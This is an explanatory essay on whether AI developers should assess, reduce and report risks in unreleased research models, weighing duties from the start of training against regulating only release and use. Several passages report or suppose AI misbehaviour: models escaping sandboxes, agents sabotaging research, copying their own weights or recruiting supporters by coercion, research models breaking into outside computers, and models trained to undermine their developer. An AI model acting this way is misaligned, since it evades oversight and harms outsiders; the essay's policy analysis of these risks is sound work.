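# Whether AI developers should assess and reduce risks in research systems they never release

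## Unreleased AI systems and when safety duties usually begin

An unreleased research system is an AI model, or a version of one, that its developer trains or tests without making it available to outside users. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic routinely make them. Many are early versions of a product or experiments that never lead to one. A few are powerful models that employees use every day but the company never releases to the public.

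AI safety rules have mostly focused on release. Developers test a model shortly before outsiders can use it, and their obligations begin at about that point. People disagree about whether that is the right point. To understand the disagreement, it helps to know what happens to a model before then, who has access to it, and what tools it has.

### From plan to release

The argument mainly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, estimates that building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

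In the planning stage, no model exists, so nobody can misuse or steal one. Staff decide how large the model will be, how much computing power it will get and what data it will learn from. They can already remove some dangerous material from the training data and forecast what the finished model will be able to do, though they have nothing to test.

Initial training, or pre-training, comes next. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage the model has no tools and takes no actions in the world. The developer's engineers can access it, and because some developers rent their chips, the weights may be stored on another company's machines. Anyone who holds the weights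 can run and alter the model.

In reinforcement learning, the model starts attempting tasks, and the training software adjusts its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the task is to repair a program, the model needs somewhere to run code. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says the company runs such tasks inside sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments that should have no general access to its computer clusters. It acknowledges that mistakes in setting up a sandbox could sometimes let a model as capable as Mythos Preview get out.

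By now, more people also have access to the unreleased model, including some who are not employees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes workers the company finds through outside data platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. These workers can have a very large number of conversations with models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period, ending in April 2026, when contractors used Anthropic models without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

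Testing overlaps with training. Developers save copies of the model, called snapshots, at various points and test several of them. Employees do much of this work, but Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to examine risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Testers often give the model extensive tools. Anthropic provided search and research tools in its biology tests, and specialised software in some, because testing without them could understate what a determined user could do with the model.

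Internal deployment comes next, when staff start using the model for their own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as the stage when a system performs useful tasks, but only within the organisation that made it. A model's tools can have their widest access at this stage. A public chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, whereas an internal research model may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch new training runs. Employees may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that guide its behaviour. At Anthropic, staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training and security, often as an agent working with little human involvement. However, the model had no permission to manage access controls, and an employee who wants access to the weights needs a second employee's approval.

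Releasing an AI system gives customers or the public access to it. Most developers of frontier models offer access through a website or a programming interface, where they can log what users do, filter requests and train the model to refuse some of them. Others publish the weights, after which they cannot recall the model. A developer may also release a model only to selected partners.

These stages usually overlap or repeat. Developers alternate between training and testing, and staff may use an early snapshot weeks or months before the final version is ready. Anyone drafting a duty that applies "before internal use" therefore has to decide which snapshot triggers it and how much a model may change before the developer must reassess it.

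### Four kinds of unreleased system

Exploratory training runs produce the most ordinary kind of unreleased system, a model trained to test whether a new training method works. Anthropic told Axios that, as part of its standard research process, it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

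Developers keep versions of their models with reduced safeguards because safeguards can interfere with testing. If a model has learned to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, a tester who asks such questions learns very little about what it knows. Developers therefore keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with almost any request. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of an earlier Mythos Preview snapshot in a trial of how much the model could help people write laboratory protocols for a virus. Kwon and Casper report that companies also use helpful-only models in ordinary research and development, where an unrestricted model is more useful to them.

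Researchers also deliberately train some models to have a flaw. They call these "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists breed to study disease. They usually do this to test whether safety methods can catch a known problem. In one exercise that Anthropic describes, researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to undermine the company. A human investigator working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless versions. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had not explicitly trained the flawed models to hide what they were doing. Developers have to reduce the risk from models like these by containing them, because repairing the flaw would end the experiment.

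Lastly, companies keep some capable models for their staff, either for a few weeks or permanently. The public may see a model's results without having access to it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who, with the help of a research version of Claude that outsiders could not use, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

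One model can belong to several of these kinds. Anthropic's Model 2 is an exploratory version that staff use heavily, according to Axios. The main model in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never meant to release. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the model was running under reduced safeguards at the time. So the labels describe what a developer is doing with a model at a given moment. Anyone writing a rule that exempts "experiments" but covers "models in use" would have to decide how to treat a system that is both.

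### The product-safety approach

In January 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities, published an essay titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. In it, METR compared AI companies' safety policies with product testing in other industries. Car makers run crash tests, toy makers check for choking hazards, and medical device makers run clinical trials before selling their products. METR observed that AI companies' policies mostly followed the same pattern, with companies testing a model and checking security before releasing it.

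Testing just before sale suits those goods because they mainly endanger the customer. A car with bad brakes hurts almost nobody while it is still in the factory. Testing at the end also covers the version people will buy, rather than a prototype that engineers will change, and it gives regulators an obvious time to ask for the results. METR accepts that this approach would make sense for AI too if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption, but objects that a company can endanger outsiders just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally.

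Kwon and Casper studied the AI rules that the European Union, California and New York had adopted by the end of 2025, along with a US federal bill. Several of these mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper argue that the drafters still carried over the same assumptions from product regulation: that development is finished before deployment starts, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that obligations begin when the product enters the market.

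Clinical trials complicate the comparison. METR counts them as product testing before sale, while Kwon and Casper cite them as an example of earlier oversight, since drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Both descriptions are right, because a trial comes before any sale but already exposes people to the drug, and the regulator steps in when that exposure starts. Seen this way, much of the disagreement about AI is over the factual question of when a model first exposes anyone outside the company to danger.

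### Assessing, reducing and reporting risk

Discussions of "safety duties" often conflate three obligations that can apply separately. Assessing risk means working out how a system could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Reducing risk means acting on that assessment, for instance by adding filters, isolating the model, tightening security or stopping the training run. Reporting means telling a regulator, an outside reviewer or the public what the developer found and what it did.

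Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, separates assessing risks from reducing them. For known biological weapons, Anthropic assesses whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use them. To reduce that risk, it plans filters on dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. It then publishes a Risk Report, with sensitive details removed, that gives an overall judgement of the danger.

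A law can require one of these duties without the others. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that California and New York require frontier developers to describe how they manage risks, including risks from internal use, and to follow their own plans, but set no minimum standard for those plans. On that reading, a company with a thin plan could comply by describing it honestly and following it. The voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul include assessment before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training", which leaves a lot to the companies' judgement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers only reporting, setting out what developers should reveal about the capabilities, uses, safeguards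 and governance of models that staff already use.

The obligations also burden developers differently. A report takes staff time and may reveal secrets, while a restriction can slow or end the research. Someone can, without contradiction, want developers to assess every large training run and still oppose any legal limit on what they do next.

### Why the timing matters now

Delaney and colleagues count at least six weeks of internal use of Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, its first such review, before letting staff use the model widely. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its own infrastructure. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to a small number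 of partners for defensive security work, because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

Six weeks is not long by past standards; according to the same authors, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch in 2023. But calendar time is a poor measure of exposure, since companies now use their models for far more of the work. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI's goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the research organisation Apollo Research had predicted that the most advanced future systems would first be used inside the companies developing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internally deployed systems as an area where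 public and official knowledge is especially limited.

Mythos Preview was at least announced, but future unreleased models may not be. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check how widespread these views are, but neither company denied the debate in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

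If duties begin only at release, a developer that withholds a model because it is too dangerous has no safety duties for that model, even if its own staff rely on it heavily. Withholding the model does reduce risk, because it keeps the model away from millions of potential misusers. People who weigh these facts differently hold three positions. The first is that duties should begin with training, so that developers assess and reduce risks throughout development whether or not they plan a release. The second is that the law should exempt research and impose duties once a developer releases a system or puts it to use. The third, narrower than the first, is that duties should extend only to the riskiest unreleased work, such as the most capable models that companies run internally.

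## The case for duties from the start of training

People who want safety duties to begin with training build on METR's objection to the product-safety approach, which is that a powerful model can harm people who never chose to use it, even before its release. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and the standard example is factory pollution. A factory is responsible for its pollution even before it sells anything, and METR thinks about AI development in much the same way.

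### How an unreleased model could harm outsiders

Theft is the simplest way for an unreleased model to cause harm outside the developer. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. METR adds that thieves may also want the developer's research secrets so they can build their own models. Testing a model shortly before release does little about either kind of theft, because someone may steal the model before the test shows that it is dangerous.

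People who already have access to a model could also cause harm. METR thinks employees might misuse it for ideological or practical reasons, and they often work with fewer safeguards than the public does. An AI company has far fewer employees than users, so there are fewer potential culprits. But METR doubts that society wants a few individuals deciding in secret how to use extremely powerful systems. That worry applies to a company's leaders as well as to rogue engineers, and a test that the leaders commission and read themselves would do little to restrain them.

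A model could also do something that nobody at the company intended. In January 2025, METR predicted that AI agents could sabotage research, copy their own weights off the company's hardware, or gather human supporters through persuasion or coercion, and that this could happen during training as well as internal use. In incidents that became public in July 2026, unreleased research models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents make the prediction harder to dismiss, although breaking into a computer is very different from recruiting supporters.

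METR also argues in a footnote that the risk of theft makes training "much less reversible" than use, and this may be the best reason to start early. A company can stop criminals from misusing a public chatbot by taking it offline, and stop employees from misusing an internal model by cutting off their access. Stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. Deleting the weights would remove it if nobody had copied them, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has little reason to do that.

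These dangers begin at different times. When training starts from scratch, the weights are more or less random numbers, and they become worth stealing only as the model improves. Staff can misuse the model once they can send it requests, and it can act on other computers only after someone gives it tools. The case for starting earlier than that is that some precautions, such as rebuilding a company's security, take months to prepare. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

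### What METR recommends

METR considers testing before release necessary, but wants companies to do more at earlier stages. It says they should test models sooner, forecast what future ones will be able to do, and avoid building a model whose dangers their safeguards cannot handle. It also says they should secure the weights they have before training a more powerful model, and monitor what employees and AI agents do with models inside the company.

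METR also asks developers to publish their policies on when to scale up, how to disclose dangerous capabilities, and how to reduce the risks of development and internal use. It wants much stronger protection for whistleblowers because outsiders would have trouble checking whether a company follows such policies.

Most of these duties are more modest than "duties from the start of training" suggests. At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, which may be months after training begins. Before then, it mostly asks for forecasts and good security. It is also concerned with powerful models, such as those that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. A university group training a small model to sort pictures of galaxies would have very few duties.

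### The argument from public consent

METR also argues that a company may be putting people at risk without their knowledge or consent when it builds a model in secret and announces it only at release. It concludes that the public deserves to know how the company is reducing those risks, and that independent experts should scrutinise the measures.

Part of the argument is that early duties would give people time to prepare. METR gives the example of image generators without the usual safeguards, which can make extremely realistic pictures of any scene. People who know that such models exist can be suspicious of a shocking photograph, which makes it harder for a malicious user to fool them.

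"Consent" overstates what METR proposes, because people who read a company's policy may disagree with it and have no way to stop the training run. People who live near a chemical plant do not individually consent to it either, but they have a say through the legislature that writes the rules and the agency that enforces them. If AI should work the same way, METR's argument supports public rules for risky development but does not settle how strict they should be. A legislature could consider the argument and still exempt research, but that would be easier to defend than an arrangement in which nobody outside the company considers the question.

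### When release plans change

When a developer starts training a model, it may not know whether it will release it, because the model may turn out to be more dangerous than expected. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from the public. By late November 2026, it had also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that the pause is to last until Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, improve.

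If a law applied only to models that a developer intended to release, a developer that honestly planned only an experiment would have no duties. If it later decided to sell the model, it would be too late for some precautions. It could not remove dangerous virology papers from the training data without training the model again, and it could not protect weights that someone had already copied. A less honest developer could avoid the duties during training by calling every model an experiment.

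A law that applied only after release would not require guessing at anyone's intentions, but it would exclude the models that Anthropic is holding back.

A law could answer part of this argument by requiring a full assessment before any release, however late the company decided on one. A company that changed its mind would have to wait, which would cost it money but would not hurt anyone else. This works well for refusal training, output filters and customer monitoring, which a developer can add to a finished model. It does not work for filtering training data or securing weights, or for harm that happens before the decision. So the argument from changing plans depends a good deal on METR's argument that unreleased models can do harm, because if they were harmless, a late decision to release one would mostly just delay the release.

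### Permission before training

Under the proposals so far, a developer must assess and reduce risks but can still go ahead. Some people want a regulator to be able to refuse permission.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for "approval regulation", under which a company needs explicit permission from a regulator before it can sell a product or, in some cases, develop one. The plan is based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. A company would need a Training Authorization before starting any training run above some large threshold of computing power. The authorization would set out details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress. The regulator would also verify that the agreed safety and security measures were in place.

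The regulator would then monitor the training. Meanwhile, it would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the company could deploy it and which precautions had to continue.

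*Certified Safe* opens with a story from drug regulation. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid version of a common treatment for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

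This is a strong argument for testing before sale, but a much weaker one for requiring a company to get permission to train a model, because the deaths came from selling the drug, not from mixing it in a laboratory. *Certified Safe* recommends oversight from early development onwards for better reasons, which are specific to AI. Someone can steal a model during development, and a company could evade a rule about deployment by quietly deploying the model internally.

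A regulator deciding whether to permit a training run could judge only the company's forecasts and precautions, because the model would not exist yet. Aviation and drug regulators, by contrast, look at evidence from the product itself. *Certified Safe* suggests estimating the model's capabilities at checkpoints during training to find out how predictable and manageable its progress is.

It acknowledges several difficulties. Regulators would need a specific and complete list of requirements, and experiments that reliably showed whether a model met them. Computing power might be a poor way to separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the process could slow American innovation. One of its urgent recommendations is that agencies, companies and researchers get better at evaluating models.

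### Amodei's proposal

Two years later, Amodei (2026), the head of a frontier AI company, asked for something similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines possible US legislation to make companies assess risks, accept outside testing and limit how fast AI improves itself. According to Parekh's summary, the plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed outside testers could block internal training as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

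The plan also includes a waiting period to limit recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. No system can do this yet, but AI already speeds up AI development. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

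Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a proposal under which a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help make future frontier models more capable for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Training could continue during the waiting period, with engineers building the next model themselves or with help from older ones. But a new model could not immediately start work on its replacement, which would give people some time to examine it first.

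Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If the model had counted as a big enough advance, a 60-day wait starting on the first day of staff use would have kept staff from using it for that kind of research until after the announcement, whether or not Anthropic planned to release it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself, during which staff can still use a new model for safety and security work. Häggström thinks this is hopelessly weak. Suppose, he writes, that AI needs six more generations to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits would add up to between 360 and 540 days, which is far more useful. Häggström would still rather the company stopped altogether.

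Amodei rejects that as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. But he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The gap between 14 days and 60 days shows why Amodei wants a law. In a passage that Lotz quotes, Amodei wrote that even the six-week delay to pre-training was "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone gives up part of its lead, but it would give up much less if the law made its competitors wait too.

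### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it should restrain (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the same rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now making.

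Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, which gives grounds for suspecting his motives. But Karpf still thinks an unregulated race could produce the worst possible outcomes, whereas Sacks says that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (quoted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Giving a government agency the power to block training would partly address this objection, provided the companies did not also write the agency's rules.

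Sacks's point about small custom models is less of a problem for the November plan, because the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. A firm that adapts a small model to process insurance claims should fall outside it, though an actual law might still cover that firm. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic wrote, that used a threshold of 10^25 computing operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post, in which he said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

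Computing gets cheaper, so a training run that is exceptional now will eventually be ordinary. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but a weak one to requiring Anthropic or OpenAI to assess their largest runs. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones people can download and customise. A law narrow enough to satisfy Sacks would leave those models to other rules.

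The waiting period would also be a strange way for a leading company to protect its lead, because it would apply first to whichever company had just trained a much more capable model, while a rival with a weaker one could carry on. Sacks is probably right, though, that a large company can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a newcomer to the frontier can.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei mentions that Anthropic has supported regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. This shows that the company has held the view for some time, but it does not answer the complaint about costs.

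*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than make them seek approval. Companies would then take care because they would have to pay for the harm their products did. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants to keep existing liability but says that it cannot ensure safety on its own. He adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. A company that wanted regulation to protect it from smaller competitors would normally want protection from lawsuits too. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient, because the incentives do not align.

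Product liability law is also poorly suited to models that nobody sells. If hackers used stolen weights to attack a hospital, the hospital would not have bought a defective product from the developer. The hospital would probably have to prove that the developer had been careless with security, and it might never learn whose model the hackers had used.

### Comparisons with other dangerous work

METR says that society requires people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results, and that it should ask the same of people who develop powerful AI. METR makes this comparison in a single sentence. Duties begin at quite different points in other fields, and each starting point suits some kinds of AI research better than others.

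Possession triggers the rules for the most dangerous pathogens. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it holds any germ or toxin on an official list. People with access must pass a security check, and the laboratory must report any theft or loss. These duties apply whether or not the work will ever lead to a vaccine. METR makes a similar point about stored weights, which are dangerous because someone has them and someone else might take them.

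The comparison with pathogens is weaker in other respects. Scientists know which pathogens belong on the list, but a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, so the developer cannot detect the theft by checking whether anything is missing. Laboratories keep pathogens sealed away, while AI companies want to use their internal models for work, which could include maintaining the systems that contain them.

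European law on genetic engineering is a closer match. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, which includes storing them. A laboratory assesses each activity and puts it in one of four classes, from negligible risk to high risk. Once the authorities know about the premises, the laboratory can start further work in the lowest class without telling them, as long as it keeps a record of the assessment. Work in the top two classes needs their consent first. If the laboratory is unsure which class applies, it must use the stricter protections unless it has enough evidence to justify weaker ones.

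An AI law could copy this arrangement by requiring developers to assess every run from the start of training but to seek permission only for the largest. For a routine exploratory run, a short assessment would be enough. The weak point is again prediction. A biologist can usually classify an experiment from the microbe and the gene involved, but an AI developer would have to classify a run from a forecast of the model's abilities and might need to reclassify it as the model improved.

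A separate law, Directive 2001/18/EC, deals with deliberate release, which means intentionally putting a genetically modified organism into the environment without specific containment. It covers field trials as well as sales, so a scientist who wants to plant an experimental crop outdoors needs consent even if nobody will ever sell it. European rules therefore depend more on whether the work is contained than on whether it is research or business.

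Under that approach, testing an AI agent inside a sealed sandbox would count as contained use, and giving it access to the open internet would be closer to a field trial. Internal deployment would be hard to classify, because a model that edits a company's code and launches its training runs is neither available to the public nor contained.

In the United States, a university needs a construction permit before it can build a research reactor, and then a licence to operate it. Yet the Atomic Energy Act requires regulators to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" on these reactors as safety and security allow, so that varied research can go ahead. Like reactors, frontier training runs are rare, expensive and hard to hide, since they need huge numbers of specialised chips. But engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave before they build it, and nobody can yet do that for a frontier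 model with similar confidence. A regulator asked to approve a training run would therefore have less evidence for the decision.

Experimental aircraft need approval at a later stage. A manufacturer can build a prototype without the FAA's permission but needs an experimental certificate to fly it. The certificate usually keeps early flights away from crowded areas and bars the operator from carrying paying passengers. Pre-training is like building the aircraft in that the model has no tools and takes no actions. Giving the model tools in reinforcement learning or internal use is more like a test flight, even if only the company's employees are involved.

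The main reason for duties to begin at the start of training is theft, because a thief could make many copies of a partly trained model, which isn't possible with a half-built aircraft. Rules based only on aviation would begin later, when a model could first act on the world. *Certified Safe* follows aviation for much of its plan, but its Training Authorization is stricter than the requirements for a prototype aircraft.

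US chemical law comes closest to a general exemption for research. A company must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. The Toxic Substances Control Act exempts small quantities made solely for research and development, provided the company tells the people working with the chemical about any health risks. The agency's rules also require supervision by a technically qualified person. There is no fixed limit on quantity, but it must be no more than the research reasonably needs. The exemption makes sense because a flask of an untested chemical mainly endangers the people in the room, who know about it and can take precautions.

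Much AI research poses little risk. A small model trained to test a new method has little worth stealing, and if it has no access to outside systems, it can do very little damage. A frontier model is riskier even if its developer keeps only one copy, because anyone who steals that copy can make as many more as they like.

The same chemical law treats genetically engineered microbes, which can also multiply, more cautiously than ordinary chemicals. Researchers can often work with these microbes in a contained laboratory without notifying the agency, but generally need its approval before testing a new one outdoors, even for research.

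## The case for regulating release and use but not research

Some people in the AI industry want a research exemption much broader than the one in US chemical law. Developers could train and test models freely, and the law would apply once somebody used a model or offered it to others.

Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), sets out this view in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, but that someone who commits a crime with a computer is still liable. He thinks the law should treat AI the same way. Perault and McCune made the case again for the firm later that year in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (2025), arguing that rules on model development would hurt startups.

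Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, has made similar arguments for years. The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) quotes him as generally favouring regulation of "a particular application rather than a technology". He later told Wired that he didn't think it made sense to regulate AI research and development, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. In October 2026 he argued in Seoul against calls to slow AI down. Park (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, reports his claim that AI development, with appropriate safety standards, is safer than building jets. The comparison fits poorly with opposition to early rules, because a jet manufacturer needs a certificate before it can fly a prototype.

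LeCun and a16z both accept some rules. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test AI for national security dangers, including the ability to evade human control. It would have Congress, rather than the states, lead on rules for model development. It also suggests that developers of the more powerful base models publish some basic facts, such as who built the model and when they released it. This disclosure proposal is less suited to models that are never released, since they have no release date to publish.

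Perault distinguishes between developing a model and using it, and a model can be used before it is released. Anthropic's staff, for example, are using an unreleased model when they have it write the company's code. Taken literally, "regulate use" would therefore cover much internal deployment and exempt only training runs and experiments. That version is easier to defend than one that applies only after a public launch.

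### Most harm needs contact with the world

A model with no users and no tools can't defraud anyone. Perault's examples of harm are fraud, civil rights violations and the sharing of intimate images without consent, and each begins when someone uses a model against someone else. He compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who hit others with hammers, but lawmakers haven't created special rules for making hammers. He adds that engineers developed the protocols behind websites and email without regulatory burdens.

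Regulating use also allows rules to target specific harms. The same model might write birthday poems and screen job applicants, and only the screening risks discrimination. A rule that applies during training has to account for both uses, and for uses nobody has thought of yet.

The hammer comparison suits a chatbot better than an agent, because an agent can act on its own and a hammer can't. A thief can also copy a stolen AI system many times, which isn't possible with a hammer. Governments do regulate the making of some things that are dangerous to keep. A US company, for example, needs a federal licence to manufacture explosives, even for its own use.

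Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is "high-risk" mainly because of its intended use, such as judging job applicants. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" because of its capabilities, whatever its intended use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) highlights this distinction and argues that systemic risk can appear during training, before there is any particular use to regulate. Perault's argument is strong for high-risk systems but barely addresses systemic risk.

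LeCun has a reply to the obvious counterexample, the research models that broke into outside computers in 2026. He gives his view of the recent "rogue AI" incidents in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and Constantin (2026), *'I think he's completely deluded'*, summarises it as a problem of leaky sandboxes. On this view, the models got out because people built the sandboxes badly, and the remedy is to build better ones.

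That diagnosis may well be right, but it doesn't support exempting research entirely. If a leaky sandbox can hurt outsiders, somebody should check the sandbox before the experiment starts, and a law could require that without restricting what researchers study. The argument from contact with the world supports starting duties at the first contact, which may come long before release.

### The risks of an experiment are hard to know in advance

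In the a16z podcast discussion *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues argue that policymakers should concentrate on harmful uses until they better understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a model gives a terrorist instructions also available through a search engine, its marginal risk is small, even if the instructions are frightening.

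A tester can measure how much a model adds to what people can already do by giving one group the model and another only the internet, then comparing how well they do. Nobody can run this test before the model is trained, so a regulator who demanded the answer then would have to rely on a guess, and might block a harmless experiment or approve a dangerous one. The a16z discussion adds that rules on development are hard to define, easy to get around and likely to go out of date, partly because people can't agree on what counts as AI.

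This is a serious problem for a licence required before training, but a much smaller one for duties that apply during training. Kierans and colleagues accept that a model may develop unexpected abilities, and that tests may not show the full extent of what it can do. They conclude that developers should document the intended capabilities and known risks before training, let auditors examine the system during development, and pause to assess it when an unexpected capability emerges. A developer can pause without having predicted the capability, but it does have to notice the capability, which depends on how often and how well it tests.

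LeCun's view of AI progress also weakens the argument from ignorance. In Seoul he said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over. If he's right, early assessment is less urgent but easier, because the last model is a good guide to the next one. If progress comes in unpredictable jumps instead, there are better grounds for calling forecasts useless, but also more reason to worry about what a training run will produce.

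### Research freedom and the problem of publication

Research has value even when nobody can predict its uses. The a16z roadmap notes that breakthroughs in universities and public laboratories often lead to new companies and tools. Duties that a large company can hand to its legal department may stop a small group's research altogether. LeCun has warned that regulating research could lead to regulatory capture, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

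LeCun extends this concern to some limits on access, so he doesn't always favour controls at the point of release either. In June 2026 he attacked a US block on foreigners using two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5, and compared it to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*).

European law already protects research through a right to scientific freedom in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and through exemptions in the AI Act. But Alina Wernick and Kristof Meding, of the University of Tübingen, think the exemptions fit badly with how AI researchers work. In their conference position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2026), they argue that a researcher can lose the protection by publishing a model.

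Suppose a university group builds a system that marks exams. An exemption for scientific research may apply while the group studies the system in the laboratory. The group then writes a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that encourages authors to publish their code and models, and puts a free demonstration online. Under the Act, supplying a system for use in the course of a "commercial activity" makes it available on the market, even if it is free. If the demonstration meets that definition, the group becomes a "provider" and takes on duties written for manufacturers.

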